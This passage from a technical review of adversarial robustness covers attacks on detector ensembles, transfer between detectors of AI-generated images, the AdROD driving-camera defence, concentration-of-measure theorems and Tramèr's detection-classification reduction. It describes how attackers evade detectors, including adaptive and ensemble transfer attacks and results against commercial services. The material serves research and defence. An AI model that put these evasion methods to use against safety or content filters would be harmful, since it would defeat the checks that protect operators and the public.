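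Most of the original score was due to a failing search. The random noise made the loss so jagged that gradient descent got stuck, and CrossMax hid the useful gradients. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average while they searched, then tried the resulting images on the real defence. This alone cut robust accuracy from 54.0% to 32.6%. The rest of the drop came from averaging the gradient over many draws of the noise, and then giving the search more steps and a different loss.

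A simple check would have revealed the problem earlier. The check runs the attack on a classifier altered so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The defence makers' attack found one for only 60% of the images, so its failures against the real defence were weak evidence that no adversarial examples existed.

Fort found a bug in the first version of the re-evaluation, which had allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. The corrected version adds results from a second group that had been testing the defence at the same time. It covers only 100 test images, but the drop from 61.8% to 10.9% is far larger than the variation of about two or three percentage points between repeated runs.

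### Transfer between detectors of AI-generated images

More recent measurements of how far detectors share weaknesses come from tests of detectors for AI-generated images. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) searched for perturbations that raised the average loss of seven such detectors, then measured how well the altered images fooled other detectors. The images were 256 by 256 pixel crops, so d is about 197,000, or 64 times the input dimension of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

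Eddoubi and colleagues measure the attack's success by the percentage fall in a detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random generated image a higher score than a random real one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Because the attack altered real images as well as generated ones, it could push the AUROC below 0.5, meaning that the detector tends to score real images higher than generated ones. The percentage fall is not the share of images that get past the detector, which would depend on the threshold the operator sets.

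When the attacker had full knowledge of a detector and a budget of 16/255, the attack lowered the AUROC of each of the seven detectors to 0.05 or less. Its success varied much more when it was transferred from one detector to another. Three of the seven are built on CLIP, a network already trained to match pictures with captions, and two others share an older convolutional design. The table gives the fall in AUROC for these five at the same budget, measured only on detectors the attacker had not used.

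| Images made against | Fall for CLIP-based detectors | Fall for convolutional detectors |
|---|---|---|
| One CLIP-based detector | 77.6% to 95.4% | 3.6% to 5.5% |
| One convolutional detector | 2.2% to 41.4% | 93.3% to 99.3% |
| All six other detectors together | 86.5% to 97.6% | 73.5% to 87.0% |

Two detectors of the same design offer little more protection than one, because an attack made against one nearly always fools the other. Attacks made against one design mostly fail against a different design. However, this protection largely disappears when the attacker searches against a mixture of the designs, because some images fool both.

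The result in the last row is less general than it looks because some of the detectors left out were similar in design to ones the attackers still used. When they left out one CLIP-based detector, for example, two others remained in the mixture. The detector with the most unusual design, which judges an image from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, closely resembled none of the other six. It was the hardest to fool when left out, with a fall of 54.7%.

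Five recent detectors from outside the seven, trained by other groups, varied even more. At a budget of 16/255, their AUROC fell by between 20.0% and 81.1%. Effort's fell the least, from 0.70 to 0.56, and OmniAID's fell the most, from 0.78 to 0.15.

Eddoubi and colleagues also built four detectors from existing networks, and the AUROC of these fell by 12.6% to 27.7%. For comparison, random noise lowered the AUROC of the original seven by 9.8% to 15.9% on average, depending on the budget. Three of the four new detectors lost less than 15%, so random noise alone might have caused most of their loss.

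The attack images were fixed in advance, so none of these attacks adapted to the detector under test. Eddoubi and colleagues stress that doing well on these images does not prove that a detector is robust, although doing badly is strong evidence that it is weak. An attacker facing an ensemble needs images that pass all seven detectors at once, but the study does not measure how many would, because it reports the AUROC of each detector separately.

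The changes are also visible. On a scale where 1 means two images have identical structure, the altered images scored 0.63 on average at this budget. Ordinary handling can undo some of the effect. Saving the images as JPEG files cut the fall for the held-out CLIP-based detectors from at least 86.5% to between 45.2% and 67.2%, but it helped the convolutional detectors little.

A small trial on two commercial services gave similarly mixed results. Sightengine recognised 66% of 50 generated images before the attack and none afterwards. Hive's accuracy fell from 60% to 44%.

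### An ensemble that changes with every frame

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results in favour of an ensemble. The work is meant to protect the software that finds stop signs, people and vehicles in a car's camera images. In this field, a "detector" is a network that looks for objects, not for attacks. The attacker puts a printed patch on a stop sign so that the software fails to detect it. The problem resembles evading an ensemble of filters because the patch has to hide the sign from several networks at once.

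For each frame, AdROD generates ten networks from random numbers and shuffles the pixels within small blocks of the image differently for each network. The simplest way to combine the results is to accept an object if any network finds it, but this also accepts every network's false detections. The full system therefore keeps an uncertain object only if the networks disagree strongly about it, which is a sign that a patch may be suppressing it.

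Both kinds of variety were necessary. On stop signs, one patch attack succeeded in 72.8% of frames against an unprotected network. Under the simple rule, varying only the networks' weights reduced this to 61.3%, varying only the shuffling reduced it to 49.8%, and varying both reduced it to 19.5%. Using more than ten networks added little benefit, which agrees with the linear calculation for requirements that partly overlap.

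Wu and colleagues then tried adaptive attacks. They assumed that the attacker knew the whole design and could generate networks in the same way, but did not know the current random numbers. This is fair because the numbers change with every frame and are the kind of small, replaceable secret that Kerckhoffs' principle allows. The attacker generated some networks, searched for a patch that hid the sign from all of them and from the unprotected network, and then tried the patch on the full system.

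| Networks generated for the search | Success on the unprotected network | Success on AdROD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 19.5% |
| 2 | 62.1% | 25.7% |
| 10 | 22.2% | 15.3% |

Two generated networks helped the attacker a little, but ten made the attack less effective, even against the unprotected network. Another attack also tried to make the networks agree, so that the system would not detect their disagreement, but it did worse than the attack without that aim.

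One possible explanation for the decline is that the requirements conflict, so a patch that hides the sign from all ten networks would have to be larger or more conspicuous than the attacker can make it. The linear theory also predicts that fooling all ten would take a large change, because a printed patch covers only part of the sign and has to work at many distances, which leaves few directions to edit.

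The other possibility is that good patches exist but the search failed to find them. The search minimised an average over the networks, which may waste perturbation in the way Bryniarski and colleagues found in attacks on image detectors. The published results do not show which explanation is right, and Wu and colleagues designed and ran the adaptive attacks on their own defence. Given the fall from 61.8% to 10.9% for Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ensemble, 25.7% is best taken as a lower bound on what a capable attacker could achieve.

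The evidence for AdROD is broader when attackers do not adapt. It cut the attack success rate on cars from about 90% to between 25% and 29%, although it had not been trained on any attacks. In footage from a third party's vehicle-security challenge, one patch succeeded in 75.9% of frames without the defence and 31.0% with it.

On the small computer used in the tests, the protection reduced processing speed from 66.9 frames per second for an unprotected network to 5.4 for the ensemble of ten. A faster version runs the ensemble only when a tracked object abruptly disappears, which raised the average speed under attack to 13.9 frames per second. In simulated driving at 40 km/h, this version occasionally missed a stop sign because the sign appeared in fewer frames at that speed, which made it harder for the system to start tracking it.

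## The argument from concentration of measure

Tests on particular ensembles cannot settle how detectors in general will fare. The geometry of high-dimensional spaces offers a broader argument, which does not depend on how a detector works or where its gradient points:

1. The inputs fill a high-dimensional space fairly evenly.
2. The inputs that succeed for the attacker, because they pass every detector and produce the target output, take up a non-negligible share of that space.
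3. In such a space, nearly every point lies close to any set that takes up a non-negligible share of it.
4. Therefore nearly every input has a successful input close by.

The geometric step, from a sizeable set to nearly every point, is called concentration of measure, where "measure" is the general mathematical word for volume or probability. Mathematicians have proved it for many spaces. The claims about how inputs are spread and how much room the successful ones take up have to be checked case by case, because they concern real data and real detectors. The argument concerns only whether a small successful change exists, but *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that in some of these spaces an attacker can find one in polynomial time.

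### Points on a sphere

The simplest example of the effect is a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. The squares of the d coordinates of any point on its surface add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. The point's typical height above or below the equator is therefore about 1/√d. That is 0.58 on an ordinary globe and 0.018 when d is 3,072, where nearly the whole surface lies in a thin band around the equator.

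Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, use concentration of measure to show that even a perfect classifier can be sensitive to small changes in its input. If the correct label depends on which hemisphere of a high-dimensional sphere a point is in, nearly every point is a short distance from the other label. The isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem, extends the result to other shapes. Of all the sets that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere has the fewest points close to it, so any other set of that size has at least as many.

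Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this geometry experimentally. They placed one sphere inside another in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and trained a neural network on 50 million points to tell which sphere a point came from. The network made no mistakes on 10 million new points from each sphere.

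They then searched for errors by following the gradient, and moved each altered point back onto its own sphere so that its true label stayed the same. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average only 0.18 from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Their explanation is a theorem that holds for any model. If the model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

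$$
\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{d}},
$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. An error rate of 1% corresponds to 2.33 standard deviations, which gives a distance of 0.104 in 500 dimensions. The errors are hardest to reach when they all sit together in a cap around one pole. But a cap with 1% of the surface already comes down to a height of 0.104, and nearly all the other points are in the band just below it. To double the distance to 0.208, the error rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found distances close to this limit.

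The argument applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and a classifier can avoid errors on the spheres. A small network whose units square their inputs learned to separate the spheres perfectly when it had unlimited training data, so it had no adversarial examples. When trained on a million points, the same network still made no errors on 20 million random tests, but its boundary was in the wrong place along more than 300 of the 500 axes, and adversarial examples existed. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a method based on the distances between training points can use a modest amount of data to produce a classifier that is nearly perfect on this problem, even under attack.

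### Two theorems with different definitions

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument from the sphere to any concentrated space. They proved that if a classifier errs on some fixed share of the data from such a space, an attacker can make it err on nearly every input by changing each one slightly.

The proof applies concentration twice. Suppose that errors make up 1% of the data and that less than half of the data lies within some distance b of an error. Then more than half of the data is farther than b from every error. By concentration, over 99% of the data lies within b of this larger part, and that must include some of the errors. This is impossible, because everything in the larger part is more than b from every error. So at least half of the data lies within b of an error, and applying concentration again shows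 that nearly all of it lies within 2b of an error.

In the theorem, an "error" can be any event the defender does not want, such as an input passing every detector and producing the target output. The result therefore applies to ensembles as well as single classifiers. If an input consists of d independent entries, an attacker needs to replace only on the order of √d of them, which is a small fraction when d is large.

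Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, prove a similar result from a different definition. They count a nearby input as adversarial if the classifier's label for it differs from the original input's class. That label may be correct for the altered input, so even a perfect classifier can have adversarial examples, as in the case of the two hemispheres. Mahloujifar and colleagues count only altered inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so a perfect classifier has none.

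Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the definitions nearly coincide when a classifier is accurate and small changes don't alter the true label. The difference matters more for evasion. If a spammer edits an advertisement until it really is an ordinary letter, the filter is right to let it through. An altered input counts as evasion only if it gets past the detector and is still something the defender wanted to stop. This is closer to the definition Mahloujifar and colleagues use.

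Shafahi and colleagues work in the unit cube, the space of all inputs whose d values lie between 0 and 1. They call an input safe if the classifier labels it correctly and it has no adversarial example within a distance ε. For a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and for Euclidean distance,

$$
\Pr(\text{safe}) \;\le\; U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.
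$$

U is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube. It equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over the cube, and it rises as the class is concentrated in a smaller part. The exponent here is the one Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took from the original proof. The published theorem misprints it as −2πε², which makes the bound look much stronger than it is.

### The bound in numbers

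A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072 values. If the mean squared change is limited to 0.001, a typical value can move by about 0.032, or eight brightness levels out of 255. The squared distance is 0.001 × 3,072 = 3.072, so ε is about 1.75. This is short compared with the distance between two random points in this cube, which is about 22.6.

For evenly spread data, U is 1 and the bound is

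$$
\frac{e^{-9.65}}{2\pi \times 1.75} \approx 0.0000058.
$$

At most about 6 inputs in a million are safe, for any classifier. For images of 224 by 224 pixels and the same change per pixel, the safe share is below 1 in 10²⁰⁰.

The result is much weaker if the attacker may not change any single value by more than 8/255. Suppose a classifier checks only whether one pixel is brighter than mid-grey. For evenly spread data, about 94% of inputs are safe from this attacker because that pixel's value is too far from the middle. An attacker allowed a total Euclidean change of 1.75 could apply all of it to that pixel and always succeed. Shafahi and colleagues report that examples of this kind come close to their bound, so a better proof would not help much. They also give a bound for attackers who may change a few values by any amount. For evenly spread data, changing 128 of the 3,072 values is enough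 to succeed on over 99% of inputs.

All this applies to data that fill the cube. Photographs do not fill it, since a random point in the cube is an image of coloured static. If a class of photographs occupies a volume v, its density must reach at least 1/v somewhere, so U is at least 1/v.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated these volumes. For each class, they drew the smallest box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary, and computed

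$$
\lambda = -\frac{\ln(\text{volume of the box})}{d}.
$$

A λ of zero would mean that the box is as large as the cube. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average λ was 0.80. The volume is then e^(−0.80 × 3,072), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷, so U is at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷. Multiplying the earlier bound of 6 in a million by this U gives a bound of about 10¹⁰⁶², which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1.

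A larger perturbation budget does not make the bound useful. With λ = 0.80, the bound becomes informative only when the mean squared change exceeds about 0.80/π, or 0.25. But an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle with a mean squared change of at most 0.25, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the range.

### The volume of the accepted set

The share of the space that succeeds for the attacker depends on the detectors. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove a theorem about attacks that aim for one chosen label, which may cover much less than half of the cube. If the label's region has volume V, the attacker has to go further than the distance ε that would reach a half-sized set, and the extra distance is at most about

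$$
\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V)}{\pi}}.
$$

They prove this for labels and do not discuss detectors. However, the proof uses only the volume of the set the attacker wants to reach, so V can also be the volume of the inputs that pass every detector and produce the target output. The calculations below make this substitution and are not in their paper.

Suppose k requirements, including the target output, each halve the remaining volume. Then V is 2⁻ᵏ and the extra distance is 0.47√k. The table adds this to a distance of 1.75, which is enough for all but about 64 in a million evenly spread inputs. The table gives the typical change per value in brightness levels out of 255.

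| Requirements | Extra distance | Change per value, 32 by 32 pixels | Change per value, 224 by 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 15 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 4.70 | 30 | 4.2 |

If images fill the cube, a hundred detectors therefore add little to the distance an attack must move a large image. The linear calculation for unrelated detectors also gave a distance that grows with √k, but as a multiple of the original distance rather than an addition to it. Detectors that resemble one another would reject many of the same inputs, so each new one would remove less than half of what remained, and the extra distance would be shorter.

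This reasoning fails if the accepted set is exponentially small. If V is e⁻ᵃᵈ for some fixed a, the extra distance is √(ad/π), which is a typical change of √(a/π) per value at any resolution. If a is 0.80, as for the seed photographs, this is half of the brightness range. Making the accepted set that small would take about 3,500 halvings, but a single detector could do it by accepting only inputs that resemble real photographs.

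Shafahi and colleagues mention a version of this way out in which the classifier may answer "don't know". It can then leave most of the cube unlabelled, and their theorems no longer apply. They add that an attacker could still do damage by pushing images into the "don't know" region. That works for an attacker who wants to disrupt the system, but one who wants to evade it gains nothing from being flagged.

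But a tiny accepted set does not guarantee safety. For example, a detector that flags any input with a value above 0.9 accepts only 0.9³⁰⁷² of the cube, or about 10⁻¹⁴¹, when inputs have 3,072 values. The formula allows for an extra distance of 10.2, but an attacker who starts from a random point only has to lower the values above 0.9 to 0.9, a total distance of about 1.0. The accepted set is therefore close to nearly every point in the cube. When the volume is exponentially small, how far an attacker must move depends on the shape of the accepted set, which the theorem does not account for.

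### Whether images fill the space

Data are localised if nearly all of their probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the input dimension grows. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised in this way. (They call such data "concentrated", which is confusing, since concentration of measure is the property that helps the attacker.)

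Their theorem is less surprising than it may sound. An input is safe if the label stays the same everywhere within distance ε of it. If all inputs lie in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, the safe inputs of a class and the margins around them must fit inside that ball, so the safe inputs fill at most (1 − ε)ᵈ of its volume. With ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072, that is about 10⁻¹⁴¹. For any fixed ε, this limit shrinks exponentially as d grows.

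A defender therefore needs localisation, but it is not enough, because two classes can each occupy a tiny region and still lie right next to each other. Pal and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees a robust classifier, which requires the classes to be well separated as well as localised. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this condition generally intractable to check for real images.

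They could check localisation and found it in all three of their image collections. As the images grew from 32 to 96 pixels a side, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for the seeds, from 0.82 to 2.27 for dishes of food, and from 1.28 to 2.70 for AI-generated images. The volume would shrink exponentially even if λ were constant, so here it appears to shrink faster than exponentially.

These estimates are rough. The method needs more images than dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, cropping, compressing and otherwise altering the originals. Some classes had only 300 originals, and a box around altered copies may be smaller than a box around everything that belongs to the class. But the bound is informative at a mean squared change of 0.001 only if λ is below about 0.003. The measured values are hundreds of times larger, and no plausible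 error in the method would account for that difference.

The estimates are weaker evidence that classes are far apart. At 32 by 32 pixels, a box around the whole seed collection already had a λ of 0.43, and the figure for the generated images was 1.17, almost as high as for single classes. Most of the localisation therefore comes from the difference between pictures of any kind and random noise.

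Localised data can also be concentrated in the sense that helps the attacker. The two spheres are as localised as data can be, since they have no volume in the space around them, yet any classifier that errs on 1% of the inner sphere has errors close to nearly every point on it. Localisation therefore undermines the bound for the cube but not the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues, which measures errors as a share of the data rather than of the cube. They suggest one way the theorem might apply to real images. If a smooth function could generate the images from random numbers that follow bell curves, the concentration of those numbers would carry over to the images.

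Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this more directly in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They looked for a set that contains a given share of the images but has as few other images near it as possible. For budgets that limit the change to each pixel, they covered the densest clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the set of errors. Then they measured the share of test images that lay within the perturbation budget of that set. If images were strongly concentrated, this share would be close to 100% however they placed the boxes.

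| Images and budget | Size of the error set found | Share of images in or near it | Error rate of a robustly trained classifier under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, L2 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 52.96% |

In the CIFAR-10 row, the error set is about as large as the classifier's error rate on unaltered images, 12.70%. Concentration accounts for at most about 29 points of the 53% error rate under attack, and the rest must have some other cause. With a smaller error set of 5.94%, only 18.13% of the photographs were in it or within reach of it. On MNIST with the L∞ budget, the trained classifier was already close to the estimated limit.

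The search may have missed error sets that are even harder to reach, in which case concentration explains still less. The result shows that errors could be arranged so that most images are out of the attacker's reach, but it does not give a defender a classifier with that arrangement, and Mahloujifar and colleagues warn that there may be no learning method that can produce one. Likewise, for these images, the set of inputs that succeed against an ensemble need not be close to nearly every image, but the measurements do not rule out that a real ensemble's set is.

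### What happens at higher resolution

The two accounts of the data make different predictions about larger images. If images filled the cube evenly, the Euclidean distance to a wrong label would have the same upper limit at every resolution, so the change per pixel could shrink as pixels were added.

At the other extreme, more pixels might add no new information. Shafahi and colleagues prove that if the width and height of a handwritten digit are doubled by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, the distance that is enough to fool every possible classifier exactly doubles, so the limit on the change per pixel stays the same. Ordinarily trained classifiers became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the training. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were far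 more vulnerable, whether or not the classifiers were trained on attacked images. They conclude that the variety of the images matters more than their dimension.

The resolution experiment by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues falls between these extremes. The input dimension grows 39-fold from its smallest images to its largest. In an evenly filled cube, the mean squared change could fall by a factor of 39 with no increase in distance. Copied pixels would leave the mean squared change unchanged and multiply the distance by 6.25. The table shows what 90% of attacks needed against the most robust model at each size, with distances calculated from the published mean squared changes.

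| Images | Fall in mean squared change, 64 to 400 pixels | Typical change per value, in levels out of 255 | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 15 times | 6.6 to 1.7 | 2.9 to 4.6 |
| Dishes | 6 times | 4.5 to 1.9 | 2.0 to 5.2 |
| AI-generated images | 23 times | 2.1 to 0.4 | 0.9 to 1.2 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as the input dimension rises. That is right if we measure the change to each pixel, which is probably the better measure of whether a person would notice. But in all three collections, the attacker had to move the image further in total. The mean squared change fell because it is the squared distance divided by the number of values, which had grown 39-fold.

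The distances are also too long for an evenly filled cube. If ten or more classes of equal size filled the cube, 90% of the inputs to any accurate classifier would lie within about 0.4 of a wrong label, at every resolution. Attacks on the most robust models had to move inputs two to thirteen times as far. Better attacks might shorten these distances, but the reduction would have to be large to match an evenly filled cube.

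The trend is less regular for individual models. On the generated images, the distance for one network trained on attacked images fell from 0.93 to 0.32 between the smallest and largest sizes. The most robust model at the largest size had a different design, which compresses each image and then shrinks it to 224 pixels a side, so the last row of the table partly compares different designs. A typical change of 0.4 levels is also smaller than an image file can store, so rounding would probably undo many of the changes.

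Aiming for a chosen label required a larger change than the targeted theorem would suggest for very large inputs. The ratio of targeted to untargeted mean squared change should approach 1 as the dimension grows. At 400 pixels a side, the average ratio was 2.3 for the seeds, 2.6 for the dishes and 3.9 for the generated images. The ratio fell as resolution increased for the seeds and the dishes, but for the generated images it was slightly higher than at 64 pixels.

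These results support a narrower claim than the one in the four steps, namely that higher resolution lets an attacker use fainter changes, at least against the networks that people train today. They do not show that the shape of the space makes every detector vulnerable, since the images do not fill the cube and the distances do not behave as they would if they did. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, similarly concludes that concentration on a sphere alone is probably not enough to explain adversarial examples in practice. Bastounis and colleagues are more favourable. They acknowledge a gap between the theorems and practical computation, but they find the theory a plausible high-level explanation and expect its assumptions to become more realistic.

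Designers can also use the theorems. Higham (2023), in *Can We Rely on AI?*, points out that the way to avoid an inevitability result is to break one of its assumptions. He suggests estimating the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data really vary, and reducing it if necessary.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, start from the same fact and conclude nearly the opposite, that localised data expose a classifier to attack. If images vary in only a few directions, many other directions lead away from them. As with Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries, a classifier can separate the images well and still misclassify the points just beside them. The natural remedy would then be a detector that recognised any departure from the data, but it would not have helped on the two spheres, where every altered point stayed exactly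 on its original sphere.

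## Whether detecting attacks is easier than classifying correctly

Designers of detectors rely on the idea that noticing an attack looks easier than classifying the input correctly. If an attacker alters a handwritten 3 until it looks partly like a 7, a classifier has to decide which digit it is, while a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, and the system can then refuse to classify it. Shafahi and colleagues pointed out that the theorem about evenly filled cubes also does not apply to a system that can refuse.

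Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage of detection over classification is limited if computing time doesn't matter. A detector that withstands attacks up to some distance can be turned into a classifier that withstands attacks up to half that distance.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system, which either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on an original input x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

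- It gives x itself the correct label.
- It gives every input within ε of x either that same label or a rejection.

The first condition stops a designer from passing the test by rejecting everything. A classifier that is not allowed to reject inputs has a stricter task, because it must correctly label every input within the stated distance.

Now suppose the system receives x̂, an altered version of x that lies at most ε/2 away. The new classifier does not know x. If the system accepts x̂, the classifier returns the label the system gives it. Otherwise, it searches all the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and returns that input's label. If the system is robust on x at distance ε, this label is correct, for the following reasons:

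1. The search always finds something, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x.
2. Whatever the search finds, call it x′, is close to x. It lies within ε/2 of x̂, which lies within ε/2 of x, so x′ is within ε of x. This is the triangle inequality: a direct route is never longer than a detour.
3. The system accepts x′, and any input it accepts within ε of x gets the correct label. The label of x′ is therefore the correct label for x.

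If the system is robust on 90% of inputs at distance ε, the new classifier is robust on at least the same 90% at distance ε/2. It also labels unaltered inputs at least as accurately as the system does.

For example, suppose each input is a single number, with genuine inputs of class A between 0 and 2 and those of class B between 8 and 10. The system labels everything up to 3 as A and everything from 7 upwards as B, and rejects the numbers in between. It is robust at distance 4 because an attacker who starts at 2 can reach at most 6, one who starts at 8 can get down only to 4, and the system rejects both 6 and 4.

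The new classifier should then withstand changes of up to 2. If an attacker moves an A from 2 to 4, the system rejects it, so the classifier searches from 2 to 6. The only numbers the system accepts in that range are between 2 and 3, and it labels them all A. If an attacker moves a B from 8 to 6, the classifier searches from 4 to 8 and finds only numbers labelled B.

Any construction would lose some distance in this example. A system that accepts only the genuine ranges is robust at any distance below 6. But an attacker who can move inputs by 3 can bring both an A and a B to the number 5, so no classifier can label both correctly. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct about half as many.

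Spam and malware filters either accept or flag an input, and their operators worry only about malicious inputs disguised as legitimate ones. Tramèr does not discuss this case, but the argument carries over. If a filter accepts legitimate mail and flags everything within ε of any spam message, it can be used to classify a message that someone has altered by up to ε/2. The method is to search for an accepted message within ε/2 of the altered one. If the original was legitimate, the search can find the original itself. If the original was spam, every message in the search range is within ε of it, so the filter flags them all.

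### From a classifier back to a detector

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at distance ε/2 yields a detector robust at distance ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives any point within ε/2 of it a different label, and otherwise returns the classifier's label for the input.

Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε and the detector accepts the result with a wrong label. Every point within ε/2 of the altered input must then have that wrong label, including the midpoint between it and x. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier gives the correct label, so this cannot happen. (Tramèr states the result for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a midpoint. L2 and L∞ distances provide one. A count of changed letters may not, since there is no text halfway between two that differ by one letter.)

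In this direction, the detector rejects unaltered inputs that lie too close to a decision boundary, so its accuracy on unaltered inputs falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

Some classifiers come with a certificate, a proof that the label stays the same within a stated distance of an input. A detector can use the certificate instead of a search, and reject any input for which the proof fails. Tramèr compared the leading certified classifier for CIFAR-10 with a separately developed certified detector. The classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at an L∞ budget of 4/255, and the detector had 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. These results fit the factor of two well, but they come from only one pair of defences.

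### What published detectors had claimed

The reduction gives a quick test of whether a claim about a detector is believable. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors for digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and the larger ImageNet photographs. For 12 of them, the published results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, a breakthrough none of the papers claimed.

To estimate a system's robust accuracy, Tramèr subtracted three figures from 100%: the classifier's ordinary error rate, the detector's false-alarm rate and the share of attacks the detector missed. For a detector by Raghuram and colleagues, tested on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 4, these were 5%, 20% and 19%, which leaves 56%. The theorem would then imply that a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2 exists, while the best known classifier had 10%.

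The table compares this claim with the claims for two earlier detectors, from Feinman et al. and Xu et al. (feature squeezing), and for two others, from Miller et al. and Roth et al.

| Detector | Images | Detection budget | Robust accuracy implied by the claim | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
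| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | L2 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Xu | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr took their results as claims about every attack within the budget. The comparison makes those claims hard to believe, though it does not prove that any particular detector fails. Stronger attacks did break a number of the detectors. One claim, from Raghuram and colleagues, could not have been true, because they reported good detection on handwritten digits at an L2 budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit.

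Roth's detector is one of the two that passed the test. The claim made for it was weaker than what the best classifier already implied, so the comparison gives no reason to doubt or trust it.

### Why an ensemble counts as one detector

The proof uses only the system's final answer, so it applies to an ensemble of any size as well as to a single detector. An ensemble that withstands attacks at distance ε can therefore be turned into a classifier that withstands them at ε/2.

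This gives another reason to distrust multiplying miss rates. Suppose an ensemble has a classifier with an ordinary error rate of 5% and three detectors, each of which misses 10% of attacks at a budget of 8/255 and flags 1% of legitimate images. If the misses are independent, the ensemble misses 0.1% of attacks. Its joint false-alarm rate is about 3%, so its robust accuracy is at least 100 − 5 − 3 − 0.1, or about 92%.

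That would imply a classifier with 92% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best Tramèr could find had about 79%. Independence against an adaptive attacker is therefore a much stronger assumption than it looks.

The reduction does not show that ensembles are useless. An ensemble may be more robust than any of its members, and may come close to the limit that the best classifiers imply even when no single detector does. The argument also does not provide a method for evading detection, and it does not apply to attackers who do not adapt.

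### Whether computing time changes the answer

The classifier in the proof is too slow to use in practice. With a search radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image can take nine levels, so there are 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images to check. A gradient search might quickly find an image the detector accepts, but it might also fail, because the set of images a neural network accepts is generally not convex. Some tasks could therefore have an efficient detector but no efficient classifier.

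Tramèr doubts that this matters much for natural images, because a shortage of data seems to limit robustness there. Standard training on attacked images reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, and the errors appear on new images. For one artificial task, Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust classification needs extra training data however much computing power is available. The classifier in the reduction uses no more data than the detector did, and does its extra computation only after an input arrives. Tramèr admits that nobody knows whether this extra computation could produce much better classifiers.

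Limits on robust classifiers that hold regardless of computing time also apply to detectors. If no classifier can withstand attacks at distance ε, no detector can withstand them at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper prints ε/2, but the theorem gives 2ε.) The same is not true of limits that depend on computing time. Researchers have constructed tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient procedure can learn it, and the reduction does not show whether an efficient procedure could learn a detector for them.

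Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, give a case in which extra computation after the input arrives provably helps. They construct a generative task, where a question can have many valid answers. Under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can defeat every fixed model that stays within the paper's limits on computation for training and running the model. A defender who does additional computation on each question can withstand attackers with even more computing power, and needs only about the square root of the training budget to do so.

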